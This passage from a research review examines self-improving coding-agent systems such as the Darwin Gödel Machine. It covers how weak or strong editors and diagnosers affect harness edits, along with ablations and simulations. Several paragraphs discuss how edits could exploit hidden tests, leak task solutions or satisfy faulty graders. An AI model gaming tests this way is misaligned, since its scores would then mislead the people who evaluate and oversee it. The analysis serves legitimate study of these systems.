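The most obvious difference is in what the editors could change. Lin and colleagues let them write text, mostly skills, and a solver can ignore unhelpful ones. Faulty middleware can break tool calls that used to work, so a weak editor has more ways to do damage when it can write code. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar even with Opus as the editor. A simple hill-climbing search gained 6.1 points on a telecom benchmark when it could edit only the prompt, but 0.3 points when it could also write unrestricted middleware.

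But code can't be the full explanation. On Retail, access to middleware raised PRISM's average gain from 1.8 to 14.9 points with Opus as the editor, so code mattered a lot there, but GPT-OSS-120B still did about as well as Opus. The harnesses in the CIG study are also code, and its five editors performed similarly under the plain method, though all five are strong models. Writing working code may require a certain level of skill, above which a better model adds little. The BFCL results fit this explanation, with three editors gaining about 10 points or more and three gaining about 2 or less.

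The kind of gain available may also be part of the explanation. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, analyzed the gains from Lee and colleagues' search method, though they did not vary the editor. They ran GPT-OSS-20B up to 64 times per task, with the original harness and with the improved one. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges, the chance of success on a single attempt rose by 25 percentage points. About 21 of those points came from tasks that the model could already solve at least once in 64 attempts. With the improved harness, the model solved 7 tasks it had never solved with the original, but failed to solve 4 that it had solved before.

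The edits mostly made the solver do reliably what it could already do sometimes. To achieve that, an editor needs to identify what went right in the good attempts, which a weak model may also be able to do. It doesn't need more legal knowledge than the solver.

This kind of edit helps particularly on Retail, where the solver must pass each task four times in a row. An agent that passes a task 70% of the time has a 24% chance of passing all four times. If a simple reminder raises that rate to 90%, the chance rises to 66%. This may be why cheap editors did so well on Retail.

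Yang and colleagues report a small piece of evidence against the idea that skill passes from a frontier model to the solver. Showing the editor successful attempts by frontier models did not consistently improve the harnesses. Faithful records of the small model's own failures were more useful.

The room left for improvement also limits how much the choice of editor can matter. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, Opus as solver started at 74.2% on SWE-bench, and its final scores with the seven editors were within 2.6 points of one another. Qwen3-235B started at 20.7%, and its final scores were within 5.0 points. But the solver must also be able to improve. Qwen3-235B started at 4.7% on SkillsBench, and no editor got it above 8.1%.

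The solver's starting score also limits how much harm editing can do. Before any editing, the solver passed 51% of the tasks on BFCL but only 18.2% on Retail, so a bad edit could break a larger share of tasks on BFCL. This may help explain why GPT-OSS-120B did harm on BFCL but not on Retail, although nobody has tested this directly.

The number of rounds could also matter, in two opposite ways. More rounds give a weak editor more chances to find a good edit, provided that something filters out the bad ones. But testing an agent is expensive, so most searches have too few rounds to waste any. Yang and colleagues take the second view and recommend spending on better proposals rather than more of them. The protocol used by Lin and colleagues has no filter, because the harness accepts every update the editor writes. This makes their flat result more impressive, since no selection step removed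 a weak editor's mistakes.

Average gains can also hide how often an editor fails. GPT-OSS-120B's best single search on BFCL gained 8.0 points, not far below GPT-5.5's average, although its own mean gain was negative. Zhao and colleagues therefore simulate a user who buys as many searches as a fixed budget allows and keeps the harness that scored best before the final test. They report the gain in the unluckiest 5% of cases, which on BFCL was 12.0 points for Opus, 7.4 for GPT-5.5 and −6.2 for GPT-OSS-120B. Lin and colleagues give only one pass rate for each pairing, so their results can't show whether weak editors are less reliable from run to run.

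Finally, the experiments score their agents differently. Lin and colleagues' formula refers to the final harness, but in practice they score each task under the harness in place at that point and average over the whole run. This is fair in that no task benefits from its own log, but it gives the early tasks, which the solver attempts before the editor has done much, as much weight as the late ones. Suppose one editor's final harness adds 10 points, another's adds 4, and both gains build up evenly. The averages would be about 5 and 2, so a 6-point gap would look like a 3-point gap. The true differences between their editors may therefore be larger than those in the table.

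Scoring on tasks that the editor has seen can produce the opposite error. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a newer version of TerminalBench-2. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the solver in every run. In one set of runs it also wrote and selected the edits, and in another Claude Opus 5.5 did both. The researchers ran both setups from two starting harnesses, a minimal one and the more developed Terminus-2.

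| Starting harness | Tasks | Start | Gemini edits | Opus edits | Advantage of Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Seen by the editor | 86.82 | 90.45 | 91.23 | 0.78 |
| Minimal | Held out | 85.78 | 90.22 | 91.28 | 1.06 |
| Terminus-2 | Seen by the editor | 85.91 | 89.09 | 92.21 | 3.12 |
| Terminus-2 | Held out | 87.56 | 91.56 | 91.61 | 0.05 |

When editing started from Terminus-2, Opus was ahead by 3.12 points on the tasks whose logs the editor could read and by 0.05 points on the others. The first result alone would suggest that the stronger editor was clearly better.

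On this benchmark, Gemini got most of the gain that Opus did by editing its own harness. Starting from the minimal harness, Gemini's edits gained 4.44 points and Opus's gained 5.50. Starting from Terminus-2, they gained 4.00 and 4.05. These held-out differences are tiny. There were 225 held-out attempts, so each one counts for 0.44 points, and a gap of 0.05 is impossible unless the Opus scores come from a different number of attempts. Yu and colleagues ran only one search for each combination. The starting scores also left only 12 to 14 points to gain, so a harder benchmark might show a bigger advantage for Opus.

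## What a separate diagnosis of failures adds

To improve a harness, a system first has to diagnose what is wrong with it. In most systems the editor does this itself, but in the DGM a separate model, o1, makes the diagnosis and tells the editor what to change. If diagnosis is the hard part, much of the DGM's gain comes from o1.

### What the diagnoser knows

o1's answer has five parts: a summary of the failed attempt, a list of possible improvements, the one it recommends, a suggestion for building it, and a description of the feature written as a GitHub issue. The DGM passes only the last two to the editor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The main text by Zhang and colleagues gives a different impression, because it describes each parent as analyzing its own logs. The appendix explains that a separate model does this, and that they chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available.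 They see no fundamental reason why the agent couldn't diagnose itself, but none of their runs tested this.

o1 could be helping simply because it reads logs and code better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet does. It also has information that the solver lacks, because its prompt includes the hidden tests and their results. A GitHub issue can leave details open, such as which error a function should raise, and the hidden tests settle them. A weak model with the tests might diagnose a failure better than a strong model without them.

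The hidden tests could also inflate the score. An edit could contain the solution to a particular task, a kind of cheating that Zhang and colleagues looked for by hand and did not find. Less obviously, an edit could teach the agent what kinds of patches generally pass the hidden tests. The DGM's check for patches that change only test files is the sort of rule someone might write after reading many hidden-test results, although it could also have come from reading the agent's own logs.

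The DGM's control runs can't separate these kinds of help, because all of them keep both o1 and the hidden tests. They change which agent makes the edits, whether there is an archive, or how the system picks parents.

Experiments on other systems suggest that a written diagnosis can lose a lot of information. In Meta-Harness, the editor normally reads the full logs. When Lee and colleagues gave it only the code and scores of earlier harnesses on the text-classification tasks, the median harness scored 34.6%. Adding summaries written by a language model raised this to 34.9%, and full logs raised it to 50.0%. *MoMHa* (2026), which optimizes harnesses for accuracy, safety and cost together, reports a similar test in which the best harness reached 41.0% with scores only, 34.9% with summaries and 57.0% with full logs. The paper suggests this is because a summary hides which call in a chain of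 model calls went wrong, so the editor rewrites too much.

These summaries were not proposals from a strong reasoning model, so the results may not carry over to o1. But the DGM's editor gets neither the logs nor the scores, so it can't check o1's diagnosis of the failure or recover anything o1 left out.

### Testing whether the failure shaped the edit

Rong He found a way to test part of this from the DGM's public logs. The DGM draws the failed task at random from the parent's failures, and the logs record how each child did on many of the same tasks. So it is possible to check whether a child is more likely to solve the task that o1 read about than the other tasks its parent failed. For a single edit, the measure is

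d = Y(e) − Ȳ(F \ {e})

Here e is the target, the failure that o1 read, and F is the set of tasks the parent failed. Y is 1 if the child solves a task and 0 if it doesn't, and the second term is the average of Y over the parent's other failures. Suppose the parent failed 40 tasks. If the child solves the target and 5 of the other 39, d is 1 − 0.13 = 0.87. If it solves those 5 but not the target, d is −0.13. Directedness is the average of d over many edits.

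This comparison works because the DGM picks its targets at random. If it chose them deliberately, it might favor tasks that were almost solved already. Suppose that the failure o1 read made no difference to the edit, and that the child solves 5 of the 40 tasks. The chance that the target is among those 5 is then 5 in 40. Some tasks are much easier than others, but each is equally likely to be drawn, so there is no need to estimate how hard each one is. Adding up these chances over all the edits gives the number of targets that should be repaired by luck alone.

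Luria and Delbrück used a similar idea in 1943 to ask whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or whether the useful mutations arise anyway.

Rong He applied the test to six runs, with three versions of the DGM each run on both benchmarks: the full system, one in which the seed agent makes all the edits, and one without an archive. The analysis leaves out edits that pursued one of the designers' named goals, and child agents that didn't work or never attempted the target.

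| Run | Edits | Targets repaired | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, full DGM | 23 | 0 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench, seed agent edits | 15 | 2 | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench, no archive | 19 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Polyglot, full DGM | 53 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Polyglot, seed agent edits | 16 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Polyglot, no archive | 19 | 2 | 2.5 |
| All runs | 145 | 12 | 16.4 |

Overall, the children solved 8.3% of the targets and 11.6% of their parents' other failures. The difference of −3.3 points (95% confidence interval −8.2 to +2.0) is consistent with no effect. Rong He estimates that a true 6-point advantage for the target would have been detected 72% of the time, and a 10-point advantage 96% of the time. So a large effect is unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

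A diagnosis might also help with tasks similar to the target, such as others in the same programming language. Rong He checked this by language on Polyglot and by code repository on SWE-bench, and found no detectable effect on either benchmark.

This may be because the proposals depended little on the particular failures that prompted them. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 read three different failures, from two repositories and two different parents, and each time proposed letting the editor change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. Someone who had read only the harness code might well have proposed the same thing. More generally, the proposals were barely more similar to the issue that prompted them than to other issues the same parent had failed. In the full DGM run on SWE-bench, the proposal was closer to its own issue 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

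### What the null result leaves open

o1 may still have been useful. It was told to suggest general improvements, and an improvement that helps with every failure equally, as a better edit tool might, has zero directedness. o1 may also have been good at finding weaknesses in the harness code, whatever failure it was shown. The test can't show whether a weaker model would have done this just as well.

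Rong He argues that even a general edit should usually help most with the failure that inspired it, unless all the failures have the same cause. In a simple model from the same paper, two faults in the harness each cause 5% of the failures, no change to the harness can fix the rest, and the diagnoser always identifies the fault when there is one. An edit then has a 10% chance of repairing a randomly chosen target, but only a 5% chance of repairing any other failure, because each edit fixes only one of the two faults. Even a perfect diagnoser would therefore have an advantage of only 5 points, which this test would often miss.

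The share of failures that a better harness could fix is unknown. In the full SWE-bench run, about 17% of an agent's failures ended in an empty patch or in a loop after the agent ran out of context. Both are clearly harness problems. Other failures may have had harness causes that are harder to see.

The result is more informative about the hidden tests. If o1 had been putting solutions to particular tasks into its proposals, the children should have solved their targets unusually often. In the full SWE-bench run, none of the 23 children solved its target. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found when they read the edits, and it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to spot a disguised answer. It does not rule out that o1 passed on general lessons about how the graders work, since those would help with all the failures equally.

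### When the editor sees the failure and the answer

Rong He also ran two controlled studies in which the editor saw the failure directly, with no feature request in between.

In the first, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions while following a short page of instructions, and the same model edited the instructions. The editor saw one randomly chosen question that the agent had got wrong, the agent's full response and the correct answer. It wrote a short diagnosis and then a new set of instructions, which were supposed to stay general.

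This time the effect was clear. Of 27 edits, 14 repaired the question the editor had seen, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. The repair rate was 51.9% for these targeted questions and 27.4% for the other failures.

But the edits made the agent much worse. It scored 79.4% with the original instructions and an average of 19.0 points lower with the 27 edited versions, only 4 of which beat the original. A typical edit fixed about 10 of the agent's 37 wrong answers and broke about 44 of its 143 correct ones.

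More than half of the broken answers came from problems with length or format, which had little to do with reasoning. The original instructions told the agent to keep its reasoning under 150 words and end with a line in a fixed format. The editor usually rewrote the whole page, and in 18 of 27 cases it changed or dropped that line. Some responses then hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and others gave the answer in a form the grader did not accept. When Rong He allowed longer responses and accepted other formats, the average loss shrank to 9.8 points.

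Rong He also gave the agent instructions with three bad rules added. One told it to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, another told it to write counts as words, and the agent ignored the third. The agent scored 53.3% with these instructions. Here the edits raised the score by 5.4 points on average, and 21 of 28 beat the original. The gap between the target and the other failures was 36.4 points.

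The difference is that the bad rules caused 51 of the agent's 84 failures, so correcting a single rule could repair many answers at once. The editor also tended to change only the rule it suspected, and left the line about length and format unchanged in 24 of 28 cases. A typical edit fixed about 21 answers and broke about 11.

The editor did even worse without a failure to look at, lowering the score by 35.4 points on the clean instructions and by 12.4 points on the ones with bad rules. Seeing a failure therefore gave results roughly 16 to 18 points better than editing blind, although Rong He made only three blind edits on the clean instructions and four on the others.

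The diagnoses were often wrong. When the rounding rule caused the failure, five of six correctly concluded that the agent had rounded when it shouldn't have. But when the rule about writing numbers as words caused the failure, typically because the agent answered "five" where the grader wanted "5", six of the 12 diagnoses blamed the agent for not following the rule, although it had followed it exactly. None of these 12 edits fixed the problem, and two made the bad rule stricter, even though the editor had the question, the response and the correct answer.

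### Repairing the target without helping elsewhere

The second study tested whether it matters which failure the editor sees. For each target failure, Rong He gave the editor either that failure, a different failure of the same kind, or a failure of a different kind, then measured how often the edit repaired the target. The hypotheses and analysis method were set before the data came in. Each edited agent also answered a separate set of test questions that had not been used for editing or selection.

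With Qwen3-4B, the editor's repair rate was 20.0 points higher when it was shown the target failure than when it was shown a similar one. With Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the difference was 6.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

The study also included an agent that answers questions about a simulated shop by writing short Python programs. The editor could change the library of helper functions that these programs call. For this agent the difference was −0.8 points, which is essentially zero. Results were much worse when the editor was given a failure of a different kind, so it was using the information. Failures of the same kind usually had the same cause, such as a function that read only the first page of a customer's orders, so one example showed the problem as well as another.

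The table below gives results for edits limited to one part of the harness. The held-out column is the average change in score, in points, on the separate test questions.

| What the editor saw | Qwen3-4B: target repaired | Qwen3-4B: held-out change | Tool agent: target repaired | Tool agent: held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target failure | 69% | +1.8 | 56% | +11.2 |
| Another failure of the same kind | 41% | +1.6 | 54% | +11.1 |
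| A failure of a different kind | 31% | +1.9 | 17% | +6.6 |

For Qwen3-4B, using the relevant failure instead of an unrelated one more than doubled the target's repair rate but did not improve the score on new questions. An experimenter who looked only at the repair rate would think the diagnosis was working well. For the tool agent, using a relevant failure added about 4.6 points on new questions, because repairing one cause fixed many of those questions.

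Almost all the held-out gains came from agents with a fault that many failures shared. Qwen3-4B gained when its instructions contained the planted rounding rule. The tool agent gained when Rong He planted bugs in its helper functions. It also gained without them, because it made systematic mistakes of its own, such as comparing dollars with cents. Edits to Qwen3-4B's clean instructions lowered the held-out score by 0.2 to 1.0 points. These losses were much smaller than in the first study, probably in part because the editor could no longer change the line about length and format.

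Longer runs followed the same pattern. Eight rounds of editing raised the held-out score by about 14 points when the instructions contained the rounding rule, and by less than one point when they didn't. GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer, did about as well as the simple loops in both cases, so the choice of method mattered far less than whether there was a shared fault to find.

Knowing where to edit also helped. When Qwen3-4B saw a failure unrelated to arithmetic and rewrote all the instructions, it repaired only 8% of the held-out questions that the rounding rule had spoiled. When it saw the same kind of failure but could edit only the arithmetic section, it repaired 65%. A diagnoser that only pointed to the right section would have supplied most of the useful information in that case. In practice the editor has to find the section itself. When Qwen3-4B chose the section, its edits gained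 2.7 points more than edits to a randomly chosen section that didn't contain the problem. Phi-4-mini showed no such benefit.

The models were small, and many of the faults were artificial. A frontier model might have noticed that "five" and "5" mean the same thing. But the central difficulty is that a repair for one failure may not help with any others, and that doesn't depend much on model size.

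*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found the same problem in agents that write down a lesson after each task. The lessons often helped on similar tasks but did harm where they didn't apply, and broad, vague lessons did more harm than specific ones. This is a concern for the DGM, which asks o1 for a general improvement based on one failure, although the DGM can fall back on other agents in its archive when an edit turns out badly.

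One remedy is to show the editor several failures at once. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) compared this with showing one failure at a time, and the single-failure version ended 8 points lower. The difference was only four tasks out of 50, from one run of each version. *Self-Harness* takes the idea further by grouping failures by cause, but does not report results without the grouping.

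Failures seem more useful than successes for guiding edits. In *STEVE* (2026), a study of prompt optimization, one round of editing based on failed cases significantly improved accuracy, while a round based on correctly handled cases sharply reduced it. Many rounds on hard cases alone eventually lowered accuracy too, which *STEVE* attributes to overfitting.

### Deliberately wrong feedback

If the content of a diagnosis matters, a false diagnosis should lead to worse results than a true one. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on prompts, the simplest kind of harness. In the method it studied, a model compares the solver's answers with the correct ones, writes feedback, and uses it to revise the prompt. The paper used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for every role.

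Melcer and colleagues replaced the correct answers with wrong ones, so the editor was trying to explain mistakes the solver had not made, or to steer it towards false answers. They tested this on hard science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operations. Across 12 comparisons, wrong answers never significantly lowered the final score. But the versions that checked each new prompt before accepting it ran only five times each, which gave them a 12% chance of detecting a large effect. The versions without that check ran 30 times each and had a 79% chance, so they could still have missed a moderate effect.

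Leaving the answers out entirely hurt performance on the logic puzzles, though not on the other two sets. Giving no answer was worse than giving a wrong one on these puzzles, possibly because the solver's main fault was giving up and answering "unknown". The editor can often tell even from a wrong answer that a definite one was expected.

Melcer and colleagues think the edits mostly taught general habits, such as reasoning step by step or being concise enough to finish, and rarely anything about a specific question. That would explain why the answers hardly mattered. Similarly, *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites earlier work showing that prompt optimizers rely heavily on what the editing model already knew about the task, and reports that its own results agree.

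The feedback still helped, even when the grading was nonsense, because the editor could see how the solver behaved. Asking the editor to improve the prompt without showing it any attempts worked on the science and arithmetic questions, but showing it attempts worked better on arithmetic and the logic puzzles.

Melcer and colleagues traced one of their best prompts back to a false diagnosis. "Unknown" is sometimes the correct answer to their logic puzzles. A model acting as critic marked the solver down for giving that answer on a puzzle where one character's honesty couldn't be determined, and supplied its own, wrong solution. The editor concluded that these puzzles always have definite answers and told the solver never to give up early. Accuracy rose, because "unknown" is rarely right and the solver had been using it too often. Feedback based on the true answers produced a milder instruction,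 which described the puzzles more accurately but worked less well.

In *MetaShare*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence from a system that builds on the DGM's successor. The system keeps a record of past edits and whether each helped or hurt, and shows the worst ones to the editor as things to avoid. It scored 45% on Polyglot. When the researchers replaced the true records of failed edits with shuffled ones of the same length, it scored 38%, and without any records it scored 28%. They conclude that the content of the records matters, not just the extra text.

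The experiment has a serious flaw, which Bhutani and colleagues partly acknowledge. During the runs, the full system switched the solver to a different OpenAI model. It scored 34% when the solver's model stayed the same, so the switch accounts for 11 of the 17 points between 28% and 45%. The runs with shuffled records scored above 34%, so they probably switched models too, perhaps later or less often. That difference in switching might explain the 7-point gap between true and shuffled records. MetaShare's records also differ from a diagnosis of a failed task because they describe failed edits. An editor might gain more from learning that an idea has already been tried than from learning why one task went wrong.

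### When the agent is not at fault

All these methods assume that a failed task reveals something wrong with the agent. Yusen Hu's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), examines that assumption. Its agents attempt each task only once and build up written advice as they go, using a method called ACE (Agentic Context Engineering).

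Hu first tried to improve the part of the system that writes the advice by giving it its own memory. Neither of the two versions reliably beat the ordinary method on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that *Self-Harness* also used. With a smaller model, the version with memory wrote much longer advice and did worse.

Hu then moved to Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied tools, where ACE gave no consistent improvement over an agent that didn't learn. To find out what the failures had in common, Hu built an automated procedure that checked 74 frequently failed tasks against the logs and the benchmark's internal files. It found a problem with the benchmark itself in all 74 tasks. It also found evidence of a fault in the agent in 35 of them, but not in the other 39.

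Hu chose tasks that agents often failed, and broken tasks are more common among these, so the figures do not describe Toolathlon as a whole. But a system that learns from failures learns from the same kind of tasks. As the agent improves and solves the sound tasks, broken ones make up a growing share of those it still fails. OpenAI found that many of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks had faulty tests, which suggests that the problem is not limited to Toolathlon.

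A diagnoser that can see the hidden tests might notice that a test is wrong, which the agent's log alone could not show. It could also propose an edit that makes the agent satisfy the faulty test. The DGM's prompt pushes o1 towards an edit whether or not the test is wrong, because it asks for one improvement to the agent after every failure and the required answer has no field for reporting that the agent did nothing wrong.

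## Does it matter that the editor itself improves?

In the DGM, o1 decides what to change, but the agent writes the code, using a harness that earlier rounds have already altered. The strong claim about self-improvement depends on this. Editing a harness is a coding task, so an agent that becomes a better coder should also become better at editing itself, and its gains should compound. Zhang and colleagues say a key assumption is that agents with higher benchmark scores are also better at modifying themselves.

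The assumption could easily be wrong. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that doubts about it led the builders of the Huxley-Gödel Machine to judge agents by how well their descendants perform.

### Two runs with a part removed

Zhang and colleagues tested the claim with an ablation, a run that leaves out one part of the system. In both the full DGM and this fixed-editor ablation, o1 writes a feature request in each round. In the full DGM, the parent carries out the request on its own code, using whatever tools it has acquired. In the ablation, the seed agent always edits the parent's code instead. Children that work still join the archive and can become parents, so the solver's harness can accumulate changes over many rounds while the editor's harness stays the same.

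The no-archive ablation instead lets each agent edit itself but keeps only the latest agent that can still edit code, and that agent is always the next parent. Benchmark scores no longer affect which agent becomes the parent. When an agent makes a bad edit, every later agent inherits it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a greedy version, which still edits itself but always builds on the best agent so far, much as SICA does. The table shows the best score in each run, measured on the tasks used for the search.

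| Run | Who edits | Next parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent, no edits | – | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | The parent | Drawn from the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | The parent | Best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor | The seed agent | Drawn from the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The parent | Latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fixed-editor run improved early and then levelled off. The no-archive run hardly improved at all.

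On SWE-bench, letting the editor change therefore added 11 of the 30 points, and the seed agent gained the other 19 by making every edit itself. By the same calculation, the archive added 27 points. On Polyglot, the seed agent gained 14 of the 24 points.

*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) treats these results as evidence of a recursive process. It argues that if the DGM's gains came only from a fixed agent repeatedly designing other agents, the fixed-editor run should have been competitive, and it wasn't. That is a fair reading of the table, but the 11-point gap on SWE-bench could be due to chance, since there was only one run of each kind. Polyglot gives better support. The full DGM's three runs there ended close together, so a 10-point gap is large by comparison, although Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs with the fixed editor.

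The greedy run complicates the argument. Its agents edited themselves, but on both benchmarks it finished with about the same score as the run with a fixed editor. Changing the rule for choosing parents lowered the final scores about as much as freezing the editor did.

### Better agents did not make better edits

If gains compound, a high-scoring agent's edits should help more than a low-scoring agent's. Rong He checked this in the DGM's public logs, measuring each parent agent's quality on one half of the tasks and the effect of its edit on the other half. Using the same tasks for both would be misleading, because an agent with an unusually high score was probably a bit lucky, and its child's score would tend to fall even if the edit did no harm.

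Higher-scoring parents did not make better edits in the full SWE-bench run. For every 10 points higher a parent scored, its edit gained about 1.5 points less, but the confidence interval includes zero, so there may be no relationship (slope −0.15, 95% CI −0.35 to +0.02). The average effect of an edit also shrank by about 2.1 points every 10 generations.

The self-editing agents' edits also weren't clearly better, on average, than the seed agent's. The average change in score per edit was +1.1 points in the full run and −0.7 points with the fixed editor. That difference is about one standard error, given 39 and 24 edits respectively and a standard deviation of about 7 points in each run.

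This counts against compounding gains, but it doesn't show that the editors failed to improve. A good agent is harder to improve than a bad one because the easy fixes are already in place, so an editor could get better while its edits produced smaller and smaller gains.

A run only shows each editor working on the solver that exists at that point, so nobody can tell whether a gain came from the editor or the solver. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this the diagonal problem in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. In their example, two solvers both score zero, but any editor would raise the first solver's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. If an early editor works on the first solver and a late editor works on the second, the late editor will look far better, although the two editors are equally good.

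The fixed-editor ablation has the same weakness, as Chen and colleagues point out. It measures what a run gains by letting the editor change, but it can't show that a late agent edits better than the seed agent would if both started from the same code, because the two runs soon contain different agents.

### The edits broke fewer agents

The editors did differ in how often their edits produced a working agent.

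On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts worked when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the seed agent did all the editing. Zhang and colleagues' own counts are nearly the same, at 51.3% and 32.5%. The two runs began level, as expected, because the seed agent is the first editor in both. In the first half, 43% of the self-edits and 42% of the seed agent's edits worked. In the second half, the figures were 55% and 23%. On Polyglot, the gap over the whole run was much larger, with 75% for self-edits and 23% for the seed agent's edits.

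The seed agent did worse as the agents it edited improved. Rong He fitted a statistical model to 322 attempts on both benchmarks. The estimated odds that the seed agent's edit works are six to seven times lower for a parent that scores 40% than for one that scores 20%. When agents edit themselves, the estimated odds rise slightly as the parent's score goes up.

Rong He doesn't test why. One likely reason is that the seed agent's edit tool can only overwrite whole files, so as the harness grows, the agent has to reproduce more code correctly to change a few lines. An agent that has acquired a tool for replacing one piece of text avoids this problem.

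So the editor did improve in one respect, by breaking things less often. This matters because selection needs working agents to choose from. With 80 attempts, the full SWE-bench run produced about 39 working agents and the fixed-editor run about 26. On Polyglot the figures would be about 60 and 18. But this benefit can't keep accelerating, because a success rate that starts at 43% can rise by at most a factor of about 2.3.

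Self-editing alone did not bring this benefit either. In the no-archive run, every agent edited itself, but only 32.5% of attempts worked, the same as with the fixed editor. The agents in that run never got much better than the seed agent, so they probably never acquired the better tools. The archive and the selection rule seem to have produced the better editors, by giving more children to agents whose harness had improved.

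### A simulation in which edits average zero

Rong He's simulation of edits that have no effect on average also covers the two ablations.

In each simulated run, attempts produce working agents as often as they did in the real run, and each working edit changes the agent's true score by a random amount.

The size of these random changes comes from the logs. In the full run, the measured changes had a standard deviation of 7.2 points, but part of that is noise, because the DGM scored each agent only once. To estimate the noise, Rong He assumed that the edits in the no-archive run did nothing, so that their spread of 3.3 points was all noise. Removing it leaves a real spread of

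√(7.2² − 3.3²) ≈ 6.4 points

for the full run. The same method gives 6.1 points for the fixed editor and, by assumption, zero for the run without an archive. The simulation makes the changes smaller as an agent approaches a perfect score, and adds noise of 2.3 points to each evaluation. Rong He ran it 2,000 times for each version of the DGM and recorded the highest score in each run.

| Run | Real best score | Simulated median | Middle 90% of simulated runs |
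|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Fixed editor | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

All three real runs fall inside the simulated range, so selection among edits that are useless on average could have produced the DGM's whole SWE-bench result, including the order of the three runs.

Matching three runs instead of one still doesn't prove that this is what happened, because the settings for each run come from that run's own logs. The ranges are also so wide that a full run ending at 40% or 60% would have fit too. Edits that helped slightly on average might well have produced a similar curve.

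The no-archive row is the weakest evidence in the table, because the simulation gives those edits no real effect. The score could hardly have gone anywhere. But Rong He also used that run in a more informative way. Every working child replaced its parent there, so the score after K edits is just

s_K = s_0 + δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_K + noise

where s_0 is the seed agent's score and each δ is the effect of one edit. The run started at 20.0% and never got above 23.3%. If each edit had gained more than about half a point on average, such a poor result would have been unlikely. Half a point sounds small, but over the 25 or so working edits in that run it would have added about 12 points. The edits really were close to useless on average, at least in the run that didn't select among them.

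The simulation still allows the improved editor to matter, but only by breaking fewer agents. The share of edits that work is an input to the simulation, and it is the main difference between the simulated full and fixed-editor runs, since their spreads are almost the same. That difference puts the full run 7 points ahead, compared with 11 in the real runs.

It also suggests that one pair of runs can prove little. The two simulated ranges overlap so much that, by a rough calculation, the fixed editor would finish ahead of the full DGM more than a quarter of the time. Repeating both runs many times would settle whether the full DGM does better, but SWE-bench runs are expensive, which is probably why Zhang and colleagues did not.

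### The same ablation with newer models

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) repeated the fixed-editor ablation with much stronger models and without any selection. The starting agent is an adapted version of the DGM's seed agent. It edits itself for ten generations without seeing any benchmark tasks or scores, using only the logs of earlier editing sessions, which show, for example, where a tool cut off its output or an edit failed. Each search runs two lines of agents in parallel, one that looks for missing abilities and one that tries to adapt better when a plan fails.

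One set of runs used GPT-5.6 Sol for the editor and GPT-5.6 Luna for the solver. Another used DeepSeek V4 Pro for the editor and DeepSeek V4 Flash for the solver. The table gives the success rate on 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks, averaged over the final agents of the two lines.

| Models | Start | Seed agent edits | Agents edit themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 75.0% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 81.7% | 83.8% | 86.7% |

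Self-editing did better with both models, but only by four passes out of 240 with GPT-5.6 and by seven with DeepSeek. In one of the two GPT-5.6 lines, the fixed editor did slightly better. The researchers say that more work should examine how consistently such gains arise across independent searches, which is clearly needed when the differences are this small.

One detail does fit the strong claim. The GPT-5.6 agents built a tool for reading the logs of earlier editing sessions. Later agents used it while editing and improved it several times, but never used it on a benchmark task. The editor had gained something useful only for editing, though it made little difference to the score.

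### Hyperagents and the formatting problem

In the DGM, the editor has little to learn because o1 chooses the changes. In DGM-H, the system that *Hyperagents* tests, the editor chooses the changes as well as making them. It receives only the locations of the code and earlier results, and the number of rounds left. People still set the rule for choosing parents and the method for scoring agents.

The researchers also went beyond coding, where solving tasks and editing a harness take similar skills. An agent that gets better at judging research papers does not thereby get better at rewriting its own code. They used two new kinds of task:

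- In paper review, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it.
- In robot reward design, it writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot has to walk forward. In the final test the agent must write a new reward function that gets the robot's torso as high as possible.

They ran each method five times for 100 rounds and tested the best agent from each run on held-out tasks. The table gives median scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

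| | Start | Seed editor throughout | No archive | Full DGM-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) |
| Robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The researchers conclude that the gains come partly from a better editor, and report that the full system significantly outperforms both ablations on both tasks (p < 0.05). Five runs per method is far better than the DGM's one, but still few. If the test pairs the five runs, it can reach p < 0.05 only if it is one-sided and the full system wins all five pairs.

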